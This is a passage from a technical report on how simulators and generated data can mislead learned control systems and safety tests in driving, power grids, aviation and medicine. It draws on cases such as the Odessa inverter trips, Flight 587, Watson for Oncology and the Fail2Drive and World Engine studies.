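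The same flaw can produce false confidence, which is more dangerous. If a recorded lorry slowed down to let the original driver merge, in the replay it also slows down for a policy that merges too late for a real lorry driver to react. Replay is still useful over short periods, because the policy stays close to the recorded position. A policy that brakes half a metre per second squared harder than the original driver is only 25 centimetres from that position after one second, but more than 6 metres away after five.

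Reconstructed scenes let the camera follow the car to its new position, but the original sensors may have recorded only one side of a parked van. If the car moves a few metres to the left and the other side comes into view, the software has to leave a hole or fill it with an estimate. The car may then brake for an object that isn't there, or pass a test that should have included a child behind the van.

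The hinges that engineers add to a reconstructed scene may also be guesses, because a recording of a closed cupboard doesn't show which side they are on or how stiff they are. A robot trained with the hinges on the wrong side would pull the real door from its hinged side. Aljalbout and colleagues describe recent methods that use large pretrained models to infer joints from images, but judge that a considerable gap remains.

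World models can generate both the hidden side of the van and the reaction of the lorry, but nothing makes the results obey physics. Their training mostly rewards video that resembles recorded video. A car that stops in 27 metres looks about as convincing as one that stops in 30, and the weight of a box or the friction of a wet road may not be visible. When a model generates each frame from its own earlier frames, early mistakes also carry over into later ones.

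In an ultrasound simulator distorted by Qian and colleagues, convincing images with wrong motion ruined a policy without affecting a score of image realism. The team introduced the distortion deliberately, so the result does not show how often world models make such errors. A more useful check than scoring the images is to give a world model a command with a known result, such as full braking from a certain speed, and measure the stopping distance in the generated video.

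### Solar farms on the Texas grid

Many simulators contain only one copy of a machine, whereas real machines often operate in large numbers and run the same software. Ten independent units that each shut down in 1 per cent of disturbances would all shut down together about once in 10²⁰ disturbances. If they share a setting and the same disturbance reaches all of them, they could shut down together in 1 per cent of cases. Simultaneous shutdowns have happened repeatedly on the North American power grid, and the official models did not predict them.

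Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. A conventional generator is a heavy spinning machine whose reaction to a short circuit depends largely on its physics, while an inverter's reaction depends mainly on its software. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), a decision by the US federal energy regulator, explains that most installed inverters track the grid's voltage and can react within milliseconds. Some reduce their output, pause or disconnect when the voltage or frequency changes, because nobody has set them up to support the grid.

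On 9 May 2021, solar farms in Texas suddenly cut their output during a disturbance near Odessa. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, notes in *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) that similar events had already occurred in California. After a second disturbance at Odessa in 2022, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2022), attributed 1,115 megawatts of lost output to plants with one manufacturer's inverters. These had disconnected because of excess current, excess voltage or a "phase jump", an abrupt shift in the timing of the alternating voltage.

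The phase-jump setting is a detail that planners might easily leave out, but it can matter. The inverters disconnected when the timing shifted by more than 15 degrees, which is about 0.7 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. This protection is meant to stop small solar installations from energising a local line that repair workers believe is dead. According to ERCOT, neither the high-voltage grid nor the inverters needed it, but a product certificate required it. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or switching the protection off.

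NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. About 10,000 of those megawatts were lost between 2020 and 2024. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) adds that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them.

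Wrong parameter values were one reason. NERC asked plant owners for the settings in use and compared them with the settings in the models of 150 plants. The table gives the share of cases in which they matched.

| Setting | Owner's model file | Model of the whole regional grid |
|---|---|---|
| Response to frequency changes on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
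| Low voltage at which fault mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which fault mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The owners had also entered their model values by hand on a form. For the low-voltage setting, the form and the model file agreed in 93 per cent of cases, so comparing the two would have suggested that the models were correct. Some of the mismatches between models and field settings may come from mistakes in the reported field settings, since many owners did not have the information and had to ask manufacturers or consultants. But those owners could not have checked their models either.

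The other reason was the type of model. Planners have mostly used "positive-sequence" models, which track the overall size and timing of the voltage and treat the grid's three phases as balanced. These are fast enough to simulate a whole regional grid, but they can miss what happens within a fraction of a cycle. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model computes the voltage waveform itself. Thant's *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* describes how NERC engineers used EMT models to reproduce a real oscillation and found that including the delay in the plants' metering was critical.

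Planners built these models for their own studies, but the same errors would have affected any grid controller trained on them. The controller would have learned from simulations in which solar farms stay connected through faults that disconnect real ones.

FERC responded by ordering new standards in October 2023, and in 2025 it approved rules on how plants must ride through a disturbance. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2025, though the actions it called essential were voluntary. The modelling standards that FERC approved in February 2026 are mandatory, and they distinguish verification from validation. Verification means comparing the model's structure and values with the documented design and settings of the equipment, which can catch a wrong threshold. Validation means comparing the model's results with measurements, which can also expose a mechanism that nobody wrote down.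 Planners must compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months.

Plant owners must also supply EMT models, except for older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports one. Six regional grid operators, including ERCOT, objected that they could not assess reliability accurately without models of those older plants. NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress the plants to build the models, which could itself endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models with values from similar plants. FERC agreed with NERC. The exemption is understandable, but it leaves planners using other plants' values for some of the plants they know least about. *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) gives 4 November 2026 as the target date for submitting the last set of standards, which covers planning and operational studies.

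### Choosing how much detail to include

Adding detail to a simulator can make it worse for training. Detail takes computing time, so the policy gets less practice, which is one reason the crude simulator of Truong and colleagues trained the better robot. Detail also adds parameters, and a small set of real records may not be enough to determine them.

Stopping a car is a simple example. If the brakes take τ seconds to respond and the friction coefficient is μ, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of

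d = vτ + v²/(2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the only real tests are at 10 metres per second, and the car stops in 9.4 metres. A delay of 0.3 seconds with a friction of 0.8 fits this result, and so does a delay of 0.1 seconds with a friction of 0.61. At 30 metres per second, the first pair of values gives a stopping distance of 66 metres and the second gives 78. More low-speed tests would not settle the matter. The engineer needs a test at a higher speed or a direct measurement of the delay, and until then the second parameter gives the simulator an accuracy that it doesn't really have.

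It is better to start from the safety decision and find out which properties could change it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds stops in 17.3 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8 and in 19.4 metres if it is 0.7. That difference decides whether the car hits a pedestrian 18 metres away, but it doesn't matter if the pedestrian is 40 metres away. The engineer can vary each uncertain property across its plausible range, and spend time and measurements on those that turn a safe outcome into an accident. If rendering the road surface more finely changes neither when the car detects the pedestrian nor how it brakes, the extra detail isn't worth adding.

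Aljalbout and colleagues cite research on robot control in which models that were most accurate in high-scoring situations produced better controllers than models that were equally accurate everywhere. Safety engineers can't simply copy this approach, because accidents are low-scoring situations, and a model tuned this way could be least accurate where a mistake would hurt someone. For a safety-critical system, the model has to be most accurate around the boundary between a near miss and a crash.

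One organisation may need several levels of fidelity. NERC considers standard library models sufficient for building the shared model of a whole regional grid, but recommends equipment-specific models for detailed reliability studies, such as those planners run before connecting a new plant.

Engineers can also change the machine so that the simulator does not need to be as accurate. A robot that uses depth measurements instead of colour images avoids much of the difficulty of simulating light. If the robot moves slowly, errors in simulated forces and delays matter less, and motors with consistent output are easier to model. When a known mechanism is too complicated to model with equations, engineers can train a neural network on the difference between the simulator and real measurements, and add its output as a correction. Researchers have done this for the airflow around fast drones. The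 correction depends on the quality and range of those measurements, though, and if nobody has recorded a drone in a violent gust, the network has to extrapolate.

Developers have little published evidence about which simulator errors matter most. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, only 61 reported measurements for more than one of these: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Those 61 do not establish that a particular discrepancy between the simulator and the real world caused a wrong test result.

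## What a learned system takes from a flawed simulator

A simulator error harms a learned system only if the error changes what the policy does. A policy may exploit an error that raises its score, or rely on a cue that exists only in the simulated data. It may never learn to respond to something the simulator leaves out, and it may learn the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulated cases.

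### Exploiting errors

During training, the learning algorithm tries many variations in behaviour and keeps those that score well in the simulator, whether they do so because the behaviour is good or because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, and that running such a policy on a real robot can endanger people nearby.

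Suppose a braking simulator wrongly doubles the tyres' grip when the brake pressure is between 70 and 71 per cent of the maximum. An engineer testing random pressures would encounter the error about once in a hundred stops, and the average stopping distance would look almost right. A learning algorithm rewarded for stopping quickly will find the faulty band and use it every time. From 20 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a real car needs about 25 metres to stop, but the simulated car only about 13. If the policy learns to start braking 13 metres before a crossing, the real car will still be travelling at about 14 metres per second when it gets there.

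The error affects 1 per cent of the possible pressures but every stop the policy makes. A reality gap averaged over ordinary driving can therefore badly understate the harm. An engineer can catch this error because no ordinary car stops from that speed in 13 metres. If the wrong entry had added only 10 per cent to the grip, the result would have looked plausible.

### Choosing the best of many policies

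Developers usually train many policies with different settings, save copies at different stages and keep the one with the highest simulated score. That score tends to overstate the policy's real performance, even if the simulator is right on average.

Let J_i be the real success rate of policy i, and J_i + ε_i its simulated score, where each error ε_i averages zero. Then

E[highest simulated score] ≥ highest J_i ≥ E[J of the chosen policy]

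The left-hand inequality holds because the highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of the truly best policy, and that policy's simulated score equals its real success rate on average. The right-hand inequality holds because the chosen policy's real success rate can't exceed the best policy's.

Part of the overstatement comes from luck. Suppose 100 policies each crash once in 1,000 runs on average, and a developer tests each one 1,000 times in a perfect simulator. About 37 will finish without a crash. If the developer picks one of those and reports that it never crashed, the report is misleading, although a fresh set of runs would correct it.

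New runs in the same simulator do not correct its errors, which recur every time. Suppose the real success rates of 100 policies average 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator misjudges each policy by an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the success rates and the errors are both normally distributed, the policy with the highest simulated score will score about 88 per cent in simulation and succeed about 79 per cent of the time in reality. That is still better than the average of 70 per cent, but the score is 9 points too high. With 1,000 policies, the overstatement grows to about 11 points. An error that affects all the policies equally doesn't change which one scores highest, but it still makes the score wrong.

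The simulated score can also lead a developer to reject a policy that would do much better in reality, as one of Truong and colleagues' robot policies did.

### Cues that exist only in simulation

A neural network learns whatever feature predicts the right answer most easily. If programmers paste computer-generated pedestrians into photographs of streets, each figure may have a slightly sharper outline than its surroundings. A network can learn to detect that sharper outline, which real pedestrians don't have, instead of the person. It can also learn a correlation between objects. Real roadworks have traffic cones too, but if every blocked lane in a simulator has the same cones in the same places, a network can learn to rely on them to identify a blocked lane.

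Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested how much driving policies depend on such regularities. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one aspect of it while keeping the road, the traffic and the starting positions the same. They ran seven recent learned driving models on both routes. All seven had a lower success rate on the changed routes, with an average fall of 22.8 per cent relative to the familiar ones. The table shows the four models that did best on the familiar routes.

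| Driving model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |

The altered routes could be completed. The team extended a rule-based program to handle them and gave it exact information from the simulator, and it succeeded on 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes.

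Gerstenecker and colleagues also used a combined score out of 100, the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that penalises infractions. For the four models in the table, this score fell by an average of 53.6 per cent on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The average fall was 33.6 per cent where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and 7.2 per cent where it had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar.

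The roadworks tests gave the clearest evidence of memorised cues. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it does not have to detect them. Its combined score at roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the team removed the usual cones but left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a mailbox that did not block its lane, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the team removed the main warning sign.

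All four models also did badly when the obstacle was new, even if it was large and visible. Their combined scores on those routes were between 11 and 23. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so graphics differences are probably not the main cause. The models seem to have learned to avoid particular arrangements of familiar objects rather than any solid object in the lane.

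Both routes in each pair are simulated, so the drops do not measure how the models would perform on a real road. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, but they argue that a policy has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in reality. This argument is too strong as a general rule, because a policy can fail on a peculiarity of the simulator that real roads don't have. The argument is more convincing for PlanT 2.0 and the cones, since the number of cones also varies in real roadworks.

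A simulated teacher can also create misleading cues. Many driving models learn by imitating an expert program that has access to everything in the simulator, so the expert reacts to hazards that the learner's sensors cannot detect. If it brakes for a child hidden behind a van, the learner sees only the van and the braking, and may learn to brake for vans. Andreas Geiger, one of the benchmark's developers, discussed this problem in a September 2026 talk. According to a summary on the *Talks* page of the research group KE:SAI, infractions fell sharply when researchers both limited the expert to what the learner could see and gave the learner more detailed route information.

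### Responses the policy never learned

A policy has to produce some action even in a situation unlike any in its training. Unless its designers have trained or programmed it to stop or ask for help, it will usually act as it learned to in more familiar situations.

CARLA's standard scenarios do little to teach a policy to stop and wait when there is no way through. When Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the whole road with lorries, vans or hay bales, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 per cent. In one case TransFuser++ detected a vehicle correctly but still planned to drive at full speed, and it crashed.

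The researchers also put a large wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a street. The combined scores of all four models dropped from around 100 to 0. SimLingo, which relies on a camera, planned a path along the printed road. TransFuser++ also has lidar, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images, so the photograph can't explain their failures.

In another scenario, a few pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo had learned from the standard simulator to follow vehicles but not people on foot, and it hit the pedestrians in 87 per cent of runs. SimLingo can also generate descriptions of what it is doing, and these often described it as following a car or a cyclist that did not exist.

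Testing on more of the standard scenarios would not reveal a missing response, because those scenarios don't require it. An engineer first has to think of a situation that does, which is easy for a blocked road but much harder for an unprecedented condition.

### Flight 587

People can also learn the wrong response from a simulator. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, hit turbulence in the wake of another airliner shortly after take-off from New York. The first officer pressed a rudder pedal and then made five more full pedal inputs in alternating directions. About 6.5 seconds after the first input, the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

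The NTSB's full accident report describes a simulator exercise from American's training programme for recovering from extreme positions in flight. Instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy Boeing 747. The simulated aircraft then rolled about 10 degrees one way and quickly rolled past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure the aircraft rolled that far, American had programmed the simulator to suppress the effect of the control wheel and rudder pedals until the aircraft reached 50 degrees of bank or 10 seconds had passed. The pilots didn't know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

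The exercise therefore gave pilots little chance to learn what a moderate input would do. In 2002 six pilots repeated it for the investigators, using four prescribed combinations of wheel and rudder. The average maximum bank angle was between 104 and 107 degrees for every combination, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. A pilot might reasonably have learned to apply full controls and wait for them to work. In a real A300-600 at that speed, the controls work at once, and large rudder inputs swing the aircraft sideways, which puts a heavy load on the tail. The NTSB noted in its letter that the simulator did not portray this build-up.

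The scenario was also unrealistic. The NTSB knew of no accident in which wake turbulence had thrown such a large airliner out of control. In reports that pilots of large airliners filed between 1988 and 1999, the estimated bank angle was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. The FAA's simulator inspectors could not check the exercise against reality, because manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for such manoeuvres. In 1997 one of American's managers had warned that this kind of training was "very likely" to give pilots false confidence, and that the simulators did not behave like the aircraft.

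The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to form an "unrealistic and exaggerated" idea of what wake turbulence does to an aircraft (findings listed in FAA, 2022). It also found that the exercise could have led the first officer to wrongly associate wake turbulence with a need for aggressive recovery, and to develop control strategies that would produce a very different and possibly confusing response in flight. It did not state that the exercise did any of this. The probable cause was the separation of the tail fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". The NTSB named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's training programme as contributing factors.

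American maintained that it had taught pilots to use the rudder smoothly and in small amounts, and a video of its classes supports this, but the simulator rewarded something else. The accident shows that a learner may draw a dangerous lesson from a simulator even when the instructors intend a different one. Because it is evidence about only one pilot, who had also flown real aircraft, it can't show how often software would pick up such a habit.

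The NTSB uses the term "negative training" for training that leaves people performing worse than if they had received none. It suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about such emergencies because they are less likely to teach incorrect information.

### The assumptions of whoever wrote the cases

The people who write simulated cases decide which situations occur and often what the right answer is. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the policy's car. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced them with ordinary cars, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. Both seem to have learned that ordinary cars always give way.

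In medicine, the assumptions in simulated data can include its author's opinions about treatment. IBM's Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended cancer treatments to doctors. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), an article on the medical news site STAT, described internal IBM presentations from June and July 2017 that largely blamed the program's errors on its training. IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained it on invented patients, with one or two doctors responsible for each type of cancer. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen the numbers without statistical advice. STAT reported that the recommendations therefore reflected those doctors' preferences rather than an analysis of real patients.

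In one example from the presentations, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. The documents did not mention harm to any patient, but they included complaints from customers and, in one presentation, an admission that the design of IBM's studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors made negative findings unlikely.

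IBM disputed the account, calling it "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company told STAT that it had improved the program in response to feedback and new evidence, and that 11 software releases in the past year had added features such as national treatment guidelines. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, wrote that the potentially harmful recommendation came from internal testing and did not concern a real patient (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*).

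Memorial Sloan Kettering had reasons for using invented patients. It told STAT that its staff had first used real records, but that old cases do not necessarily reflect the newest standards of care. An interview in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* adds that the hospital's records could introduce bias from the particular patients treated there. Both objections are sound, but invented cases contain the biases of whoever wrote them, and they also go out of date unless someone rewrites them.

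*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. Watson's agreement with doctors or medical teams ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent, and was generally lower for older patients and where the recommended drugs were hard to get. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent after the health system began paying for newer biological drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older treatments. These studies cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the invented cases and how much from outdated guidelines or local practice. Agreement is also an imperfect test because the doctors may be wrong. If they share a mistaken assumption with the people who wrote the cases, high agreement won't reveal it.

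### How small errors add up

A simulator that is almost right at each step can still be badly wrong about a long task. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a wheel has a 2.00 per cent chance of slipping in the next step in the simulator and 2.01 per cent in reality, the distance is at least 0.0001. Suppose that the distance between simulator and reality is at most e at every step, counting both what happens and what the sensors register.

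Now imagine running one policy in the simulator and in reality side by side, from the same starting point. We can pair up the random outcomes so that the two runs take the same next step with a probability of at least 1 − e. As long as they have matched so far, the policy has received the same readings and can act in the same way, so the argument applies again at the next step. The chance that they still match after H steps is at least (1 − e)^H. One run can fail while the other succeeds only if they have separated, and so

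|P_sim(failure) − P_real(failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ He

With H = 1,000 and e = 0.0001, H × e is 0.1, so a policy that never fails in simulation could fail in up to about 10 per cent of real runs. If the policy acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps take only 100 seconds.

To guarantee that the two failure probabilities agree to within one in a million over 1,000 steps, e has to be at most one in a billion. No engineer could confirm that by observation alone. If the simulator leaves out one possible event, then by the rule of three it would take 3 billion real steps without that event to show that its probability is below one in a billion per step. At ten steps a second, that is more than nine years. The engineer would also have to show this for every state the policy reaches, and a policy that exploits the simulator's errors reaches the states where the simulator is least accurate.

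The bound is a worst case. Reality comes close to it when every departure from the simulation leads to failure. For example, if the simulator omits a 1-in-10,000 chance per step that the steering locks and the car crashes, the car would crash in about 9.5 per cent of real runs but no simulated ones.

Most departures are less serious, because a policy that keeps observing the world can correct them. Suppose a real car drifts 1 centimetre to the left at every step and the simulated one does not. A policy that ignored the car's position would be 10 metres off course after 1,000 steps, but one that removed half of the offset at each step would never be more than 2 centimetres off. Total variation doesn't reflect this correction. If both cars otherwise move exactly as commanded, their next positions never match, so e is 1 and the bound allows any difference.

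Other mismatches are harmless because they are irrelevant to the task or because the policy has learned to ignore them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with images such as snow and stickers, three of the four best models were unaffected. SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. It still stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

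## Generating rare events from few records

Even an accurate simulator produces few dangerous events if it imitates ordinary life, so engineers have to generate them deliberately. They can rebuild a recorded incident and vary it, draw events from a statistical model fitted to the records, search for events that make the system fail, or use a world model to generate a scene that nobody has recorded. Methods that move further from the records produce more new events but leave engineers with less real data to check them against.

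### Varying recorded incidents

To rebuild an incident, engineers need a recording that includes the sensor data and the positions of everyone involved. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds driving scenes from such recordings. A driving model first learns from ordinary recordings. The developers then compare its planned path with the traffic in each recorded scene and keep the scenes in which the car would hit something or leave the road. They reconstruct those scenes in three dimensions and use a second network to change how the other road users move.

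Some changes are small, such as moving the end point of each nearby vehicle's path by up to a metre. In hostile changes, the program gives one of the vehicles closest to the test car a destination within a metre or two of the test car's own, which often makes that vehicle cut in. The driving model then trains in the altered scenes and receives rewards for safety, progress and comfort.

One real incident can produce hundreds of variations this way. However, World Engine's developers acknowledge that it cannot discover a type of failure that is absent from the recordings, that the images deteriorate when the car strays far from its recorded path, and that the simulated pedestrians and cyclists are not yet very realistic. Ten thousand variations of 50 incidents also still cover only 50 places. Engineers should keep all the variations of one incident together, in either the training data or the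 test data, because otherwise the test will contain scenes almost identical to ones in the training data.

### What World Engine achieved

The developers first tested World Engine on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. They started with a model trained on about 50,000 scenes, found 5,340 risky ones among them, and trained the model further on variations of those. They then tested it on 288 other risky scenes, each four seconds long, and counted a scene as a success if the car neither hit anything nor left the road. The table compares several kinds of further training.

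| Further training | Success in risky scenes | Progress score | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Risky recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of risky scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive risky scenes, without the traffic variations | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

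The full system cut failures from about 76 scenes to 32. The developers had chosen test scenes in which baseline models tend to fail, so almost any change might have looked like an improvement. However, further training on ordinary recordings lowered the success rate, which suggests that the choice of scenes does not explain the gain.

According to a talk summary from KE:SAI, the benefit is equivalent to 14 times more training data. That figure is extrapolated from a curve. The largest dataset the developers tried had about 103,000 scenes, roughly twice as many as the starting model's.

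They then applied the method to Huawei's driving software, which had already been trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. The most widely quoted result is a 45.5 per cent drop in collision rates, reported on the project's web page, OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*. In the paper, that figure applies only to collisions after another car cut in, across 643 simulated cases. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 per cent in rare scenarios, and collisions at intersections by 24.1 per cent. In nearly 11,000 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent and collisions with stationary ones by 20 per cent.

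The comparison with Huawei's model, a strong baseline, does not isolate the effect of the generated scenes. The further training used one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones, while the baseline had no further training. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training on ordinary driving. The nuPlan experiment is better evidence on this point because it tested ordinary recordings separately.

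The developers also drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The improved model needed no interventions, while the original needed one. If both models needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, about 37 per cent of drives of that length would need none. The road test is therefore very weak evidence of which model is safer.

### Sampling from a fitted model

An archive with few incidents may still contain plenty of ordinary behaviour. Engineers can fit a distribution to the gaps drivers leave when they change lanes, or to the time plant operators take to close a valve, and then draw as many new cases as they like. This adds combinations that never occurred, such as a small gap, a wet road and a heavy lorry.

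The dangerous cases are at the edge of the distribution, where there are hardly any records to fit. Suppose 30 recorded cut-ins have an average gap of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres. A normal distribution with those values gives about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a gap below 5 metres. A lognormal distribution with the same average and standard deviation gives about 1 in 100 billion. Thirty records may well be too few to show which distribution is closer to the truth.

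Fitted models can also go wrong by treating causes as independent. If a reactor's two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, a simulator that draws the failures separately will make both fail together once in a million demands. But if one failure in 20 comes from a maintenance error that disables both pumps, they fail together at least once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times as often.

Drawing events at their natural frequency wastes most of the computing time on uneventful runs. With importance sampling, engineers simulate the dangerous event more often than it really occurs and then give each run a weight to correct for this:

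w = real probability of the event / simulated probability of the event

For example, a dangerous cut-in might occur once in 10,000 encounters with another car, while the engineer simulates it in one encounter out of ten. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 50 of 10,000 runs end in a crash, all of them after a cut-in, the estimated crash probability per encounter is

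(50 × 0.001) / 10,000 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million. Without importance sampling, the engineer would need about 10 million runs to see 50 crashes.

The real frequency of cut-ins still has to come from the records. If it is 3 in 10,000, every weight triples and the estimate rises to 15 in a million, although the simulated runs are the same. Suppose the original frequency came from four cut-ins in 40,000 recorded encounters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of four is about 1.1 to 10.2, so the crash probability could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13 in a million. More simulation would give a more precise figure for the share of cut-ins that end in a crash, about 5 per cent here, but would not narrow that range.

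The estimate also leaves out crashes that happen without a cut-in. Ordinary encounters are slightly rarer in the simulation than in reality, so each has a weight of about 1.11. A single crash among the roughly 9,000 ordinary runs would add 111 in a million, more than 20 times the estimate. Even if none of those runs ended in a crash, the crash rate for ordinary encounters could be as high as about 333 in a million by the rule of three. The engineer can report 5 in a million as the probability that an encounter includes a dangerous cut-in followed by a crash, but not as the probability of any crash.

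### Searching for failures

Engineers who don't know which events are dangerous can use a program to search for them. The program changes the positions and movements of other road users, records how the system under test responds, and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to a crash. This method needs a simulator that reacts to the system's actions, a measure of danger, and limits on what the other road users may do.

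The largest reported speed-ups come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The team trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to choose when to make a hostile move. Dangerous moments were too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning (the "curse of rarity"), so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated vehicle in simulated traffic on a highway track and an urban track. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Importance weights kept the crash estimate unbiased, but only for the team's model of normal traffic, which they had built from driving records.

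Later researchers have used similar searches to produce training data. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) first examined why a driving model called DiffusionDrive crashed in simulated emergencies. In 95.9 per cent of its collisions, it had detected the hazard reliably but planned badly. The team could therefore search over the positions of road users without rendering images. They trained a simplified copy of each driving model's planner, which let them calculate which changes to a scene would make its plan worse. They then rendered camera images only for the resulting scenes. Further training on those scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and that of another model, SparseDrive, from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. Both models still drove nearly as well as before in normal conditions.

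A search can mislead engineers by exploiting errors in the simulator, as a policy in training can, and filling the training data with accidents that could not happen. It may also find a hundred failures that are each less likely than one ordinary failure it missed. Its results don't show how often the failures would occur unless the engineers keep track of weights, as Feng and colleagues did.

The results also go out of date, because a retrained policy has different weaknesses. Engineers could repeat the search after each round of training, but World Engine's developers found that several rounds tended to make their fairly small driving model unstable. They leave open whether a larger model would be more stable.

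### Asking a world model for new scenes

World models learn from a large collection of videos and don't need a record of the particular event they generate. Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. Its engineers can change the car's route, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange roads, traffic signals and other road users, or describe the weather or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

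The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so readers can't judge from it how much the generated scenes improve the cars' driving.

NVIDIA released the first of its Cosmos 3 world models on 31 May 2026, according to the model card (*Cosmos 3*, 2026). On 5 November, it announced more for interactive simulation (NVIDIA, 2026). The driving version generates lidar data and video for up to 11 cameras, while a separate program specifies where to place the lanes, signals and road users.

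*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report, measures how well the videos follow those instructions. On 319 traffic scenes, the interactive driving model scored 0.85 out of 1 for vehicles but only 0.39 for pedestrians and 0.43 for cyclists. Both missing and invented objects lower the score. The instructions came from imperfect automatic detection, which may explain some of the errors. The scores are still considerably better than those of an earlier NVIDIA model, which scored about 0.14 for pedestrians and 0.15 for cyclists.

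Human reviewers rated the overall quality of the videos from 1 to 3, giving a 1 for severe degradation or for anything physically impossible, however brief. The interactive model averaged 1.39, so at least 61 per cent of its videos got the lowest rating. The earlier model averaged 1.65. NVIDIA's engineers say that anyone using the new models with a driving policy must validate them separately for that purpose.

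Dangerous scenes are also hard for world models to generate, because the recordings they learn from nearly always end safely. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this on two existing models, Vista and GEM, using 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. They gave each model the view half a second before impact and the path that the car then took. Vista generated a collision in 9 per cent of the scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. In the rest, the car often left its prescribed path or the gap in front of it stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

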